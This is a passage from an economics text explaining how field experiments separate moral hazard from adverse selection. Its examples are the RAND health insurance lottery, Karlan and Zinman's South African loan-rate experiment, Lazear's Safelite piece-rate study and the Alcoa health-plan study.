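Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues showed in *Asymmetric information in insurance* (2006) that the positive correlation between coverage and risk should appear in competitive markets, and in any market where insurers know how much each customer dislikes risk. As Finkelstein and McGarry explain, differences in taste can remove the correlation only if premiums are also above expected claims. Chiappori and colleagues found a positive correlation in a French dataset, along with signs that insurers had some power over prices.

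Finkelstein and McGarry's evidence depends on how well people can state probabilities. Almost half of those surveyed put their chance of entering a nursing home at zero, and 14 per cent put it at 50 per cent. Finkelstein and McGarry say their main findings hold when they sort the answers into low, medium and high. Vague answers should also make people seem to know less than they do.

The answers are harder to interpret. Someone with insurance may expect to enter a nursing home partly because the insurance will pay for it. His prediction would then reflect a planned action as well as his health. The survey is good evidence that people know something insurers don't, but it can't neatly separate what they know about their risk from what they intend to do.

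Finkelstein and McGarry suggest another test for hidden information, which is to look for any characteristic, such as wearing a seat belt, that predicts both cover and claims but that the insurer ignores. Differences in caution or wealth could also explain why people who buy life insurance and people who buy annuities both live longer than average. A long life is profitable for a life insurer but costs an annuity seller money, because the seller pays an income until the customer dies. If people bought these products only because of their risk, life insurance should attract people who die young.

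### Assigning insurance at random

A researcher can measure the effect of insurance cover on behaviour by assigning people their cover instead of letting them choose it. The best-known example is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran from 1974 to 1982. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, assigned about 5,800 people in six places to different health plans by lottery. One plan made all care free. Others charged families 25, 50 or 95 per cent of their medical bills, up to an annual limit.

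Insurance plans were assigned at random, so sick people were no more likely than healthy people to be offered free care. In 1987, Willard Manning and colleagues reported that people who had to pay 95 per cent of their medical bills, up to a limit, had total bills about 31 per cent lower than people with free care. The difference measures how patients and their doctors respond to the price.

People could still refuse to take part or leave early. About 88 per cent of those offered free care took part to the end, compared with 63 per cent of those offered the plan that charged 95 per cent. If people who expected large bills were the most likely to leave the less generous plan, spending under it would look too low. The experiment's designers had tried to prevent this by paying families enough that nobody could lose money by taking part. In 2013, Aviva Aron-Dine, Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein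 reexamined the data and concluded that spending does respond to price, although the size of the response is less certain than it seemed from the original figures.

The RAND design cannot show how strongly sick people are drawn to generous plans, because it removed their choice.

### Two interest rates for one loan

In a loan market, even a randomly chosen interest rate can mix the effects of hidden actions and hidden types. A borrower who owes more keeps less of what he earns, so he has less reason to try to repay. A higher rate may also change who borrows.

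Suppose every project needs a loan of 100. A safe project always returns 140. A risky one returns 280 half of the time and nothing otherwise, and a borrower whose project fails repays nothing. The borrower's average profit depends on how much he owes:

| Amount owed | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 80 |
| 150 | −10 | 65 |

At the higher price only risky borrowers apply, as in the theory Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss published in 1981. But this happens only if default costs the borrower little. If default cost a borrower 160, say through court action and lost wages, a risky borrower who owed 130 would lose 5 on average, while a safe one would still gain 10. A higher rate could then drive away the risky borrowers first.

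In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the effects of hidden actions and hidden types by offering borrowers one interest rate and then surprising some of them with a lower one. They worked with a South African lender that typically charged about 200 per cent a year. Its median loan was about $150, almost a third of the median borrower's gross monthly income.

In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. The experiment then went as follows:

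1. Each letter offered a randomly chosen interest rate, between 3.25 per cent a month and the client's normal rate, which was at most 11.75 per cent.
2. A total of 5,028 clients applied. Loan officers judged each application as if the client would pay his normal rate, and they approved 4,348.
3. Once the client had chosen a loan, a computer revealed the actual rate. For 41 per cent of clients, it was lower than the rate in the letter.
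4. After completing the paperwork, 47 per cent of clients learned that they could have the same rate on any further loans for a year, provided they kept up their repayments.

The surprise is essential because a lower rate that clients did not know about could not have influenced their decision to apply. Karlan and Zinman checked that neither applications nor approvals were related to the surprise terms, and every client the lender approved took the loan.

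#### The comparison, group by group

In simplified form, the design creates five groups of borrowers:

| Group | Rate in the letter | Rate on the loan | Low rate promised on future loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | High | No |
| B | High | Low | No |
| C | High | Low | Yes |
| D | Low | Low | No |
| E | Low | Low | Yes |

The lender never raised a rate it had offered, so no group got a low rate in the letter and then a high one on the loan.

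Two groups that differ in only one column reveal the effect of that column:

- **A and B** accepted the same high rate, so they should contain the same kinds of people. If A defaults more, the cause is the higher rate on the loan, which is a hidden-action effect.
- **B and D** have the same loan terms, but B accepted a high rate and D a low one. If B defaults more, the high rate in the letter attracted worse borrowers, which is a hidden-type effect. C and E give the same comparison.
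- **B and C** accepted the same rate and owe the same interest on the same loan. If C defaults less, the promise of cheap future loans gave them a reason to repay, which is again a hidden-action effect. So does a difference between D and E.

An early draft of the study gives average results for high and low rates, combining borrowers who did and did not receive the promise. A rate counts as high if it is above the median offer for the borrower's risk category.

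| | Share of months in arrears | Share of debt past due | Accounts in collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High letter, high loan rate (1,636 borrowers) | 24.4% | 10.5% | 13.9% |
| High letter, low loan rate (625 borrowers) | 21.1% | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| Low letter, low loan rate (2,087 borrowers) | 20.2% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Hidden-action effect, in percentage points | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Hidden-type effect, in percentage points | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

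Without the middle group, a researcher would see that borrowers with high rates spent 4.2 percentage points more of their months in arrears, but would not know why. With that group, the researcher can attribute 3.3 points to the rate on the loan and 0.9 to the kind of borrower the rate attracted. For debt past due, however, the hidden type accounts for most of the gap. Only the 3.3-point difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so these averages alone don't show which problem was larger.

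#### What the full analysis found

The published article uses the exact rates instead of dividing them into high and low. Cutting the monthly loan rate by one percentage point reduced months in arrears by about 3 per cent, but this result was only marginally significant. The promise of cheap future loans had a much clearer effect, reducing default by 13 to 21 per cent, depending on the measure.

The promise is also a better test of hidden action than a lower rate on the current loan. A lower rate makes the debt easier to repay, so default may fall even if the borrower tries no harder. The promise leaves the current debt unchanged and only gives him more to lose by defaulting.

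A higher rate in the letter was associated with more default on every measure, but never with statistical significance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that selection was unimportant. If the point estimate is correct, raising the letter's rate by 3.5 percentage points, about the size of the average discount, would increase the share of debt past due by 1.75 points, close to the 1.9 points by which the promise reduced it.

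The 13 to 21 per cent is the share of default that this particular promise prevented, which Karlan and Zinman describe as a rough estimate of how much default is due to moral hazard. A larger reward might have prevented more, and the lender's existing penalties, such as court summonses and wage deductions, were presumably preventing some default before the experiment began.

The borrowers had also all borrowed from this lender before and repaid well, so selection may be worse among people new to the lender. Karlan and Zinman tried to include some, but the lender sent about 8,000 letters to people on purchased mailing lists and only three responded. They recommend repeating the experiment with first-time borrowers.

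Someone may also accept a high rate because he already expects to make little effort to repay. The effect of the letter's rate therefore reflects selection on planned effort as well as on risk, and the two may offset each other. Karlan and Zinman acknowledge that their design can isolate selection on risk only if hidden actions have no effect, but here they did have an effect.

### Paying for windscreens

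Employers face the same problem when they start paying for output. Output may rise because workers try harder, or because the new pay attracts and keeps better workers.

Suppose a firm pays workers 2 a day to fit at least 2 windscreens. It then switches to paying 1 per windscreen but still guarantees 2 to anyone who meets the old minimum. A slow worker goes on fitting 2. Fitting 2 costs a quick worker 0.5 in effort, and fitting 4 costs him 2. He now fits 4, which raises his net gain from 1.5 to 2.

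If two of the firm's four workers are quick, average output rises from 2 to 3. The new pay also attracts a quick worker who could net 1.8 elsewhere and would have refused the hourly job. If he replaces one of the slow workers, average output rises to 3.5, a total increase of 75 per cent. A researcher who follows the original workers can attribute 50 percentage points of this increase to extra effort and 25 to the change in staff.

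Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, used this method at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, new managers gradually moved its workers from hourly pay to piece rates with a guaranteed minimum. The version published in 2000 covers about 3,000 workers over 19 months. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent, and about half of this came from the same workers producing more. The company also became better at hiring and keeping productive workers. The 1996 version put the total gain at about 36 per cent, more than half of it from the same workers.

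Safelite did not randomly choose which workers to move to piece rates, and its new managers may have made other improvements at the same time. Lazear's main defence is that the change was gradual, so he could compare workers on the two systems in the same period. He also found that the gain was not a Hawthorne effect, a temporary improvement that occurs just because something has changed.

A small experiment in British Columbia supports his estimate of the effect on effort. Nine tree planters were randomly assigned to fixed wages on some days and piece rates on others. They planted about 20 per cent more under piece rates. Selection cannot explain the difference, because the same people worked under both systems.

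Safelite is also an especially favourable case for piece rates. Managers could easily count the windscreens each worker fitted, and measured quality did not suffer, unlike in the Chinese factories where bonuses for quantity led to more defects. Helper, Kleiner and Wang note that piece rates have been declining in manufacturing for decades. Lazear concludes only that the method of pay matters, since firms that keep hourly wages may gain more from better quality or cheaper monitoring than they lose in output.

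The balance between effort and selection may be different for executives. *Output-Based Pay* (2003) argues that the usual incentive explanation for their variable pay seems inconsistent with much of the data, and considers whether such pay instead helps firms attract or keep the right people.

### When people choose cover and respond to it

Random assignment shows how people respond to insurance cover on average, but people who choose their own cover may respond differently. Einav, Finkelstein and their colleagues examined this possibility in their 2013 study of selection on moral hazard.

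Researchers studied employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium company that introduced new health plans with higher charges for patients. Unionised workers moved to the new plans at different times because their contracts expired in different years. The researchers compared workers who had already moved with those who had not to estimate how insurance cover affected medical spending. They could then use workers' choices among the new plans to study who wanted the most generous ones.

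The researchers found that insurance cover raised some workers' spending much more than others', and that workers whose spending rose more tended to choose more cover. This selection was about as important as selection on health, and more important than selection on attitudes to risk.

This matters to an employer who wants to save money by offering a plan with a high deductible. In the earlier example of steady and responsive patients, taking full insurance away from everyone would reduce average spending by 300, all of it from the responsive patients. But if employees could choose and only steady patients gave up full insurance, spending would not fall. The researchers found that ignoring this kind of selection could lead an employer to overestimate the saving from a new high-deductible plan.

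These estimates rely more on a model than those from a lottery. Nobody can observe what a worker would have spent under a different plan in the same year, so the researchers infer his response to insurance from his choices and spending, using assumptions about how he weighs health against money. The staggered contracts provide good evidence that spending responds to cover, but the estimates of how much health, caution and expected behaviour each explain workers' choices depend more on those assumptions.

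### How large is each effect?

| Setting | Change in terms | Hidden-action effect | Hidden-type effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND health plans | Patients pay 95% of their bills, up to a limit, instead of nothing | Spending falls by about 31% | Not measured |
| South African loans | Good repayment earns a low rate on future loans | Default falls by 13 to 21% | Not measured by this change |
| South African loans | The letter offers a higher rate | Not measured by this change | Default rises, but not significantly |
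| Safelite | Piece rates replace hourly pay | About half of a 44% rise in output | Much of the rest |
| Tree planting | Piece rates replace fixed wages | Output rises by about 20% | Ruled out by the design |

We can't use these percentages to rank the settings, because the incentives changed by such different amounts. A promise of cheaper loans next year is a weaker incentive than having to pay almost all of one's medical bills. But in each setting where researchers isolated a substantial change in incentives, people changed their behaviour enough to matter to an insurer, lender or employer.

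The evidence on hidden types is more mixed. Much seems to depend on what the agent and the principal have each learned about the agent. New drivers may know little more about their risk than their insurer does, while experienced drivers may know much more. A lender can also learn about its clients over time. In the early draft of the South African study, the effect of the letter's rate was 43 per cent smaller for a client with the average number of previous loans, about four, than for one with none. But clients who borrow often may have been different from the start, so this doesn't prove that the lending relationship reduced the problem.

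Effects may also vary among people in the same market. The draft divides the borrowers by sex and finds clear signs of selection only among women and of hidden action only among men. The difference between the sexes was significant for the two interest rates but not for the promise of cheap future loans, and the authors had no good explanation for it. An average across all of this lender's clients could therefore be a poor guide to which remedy would work for a particular group.
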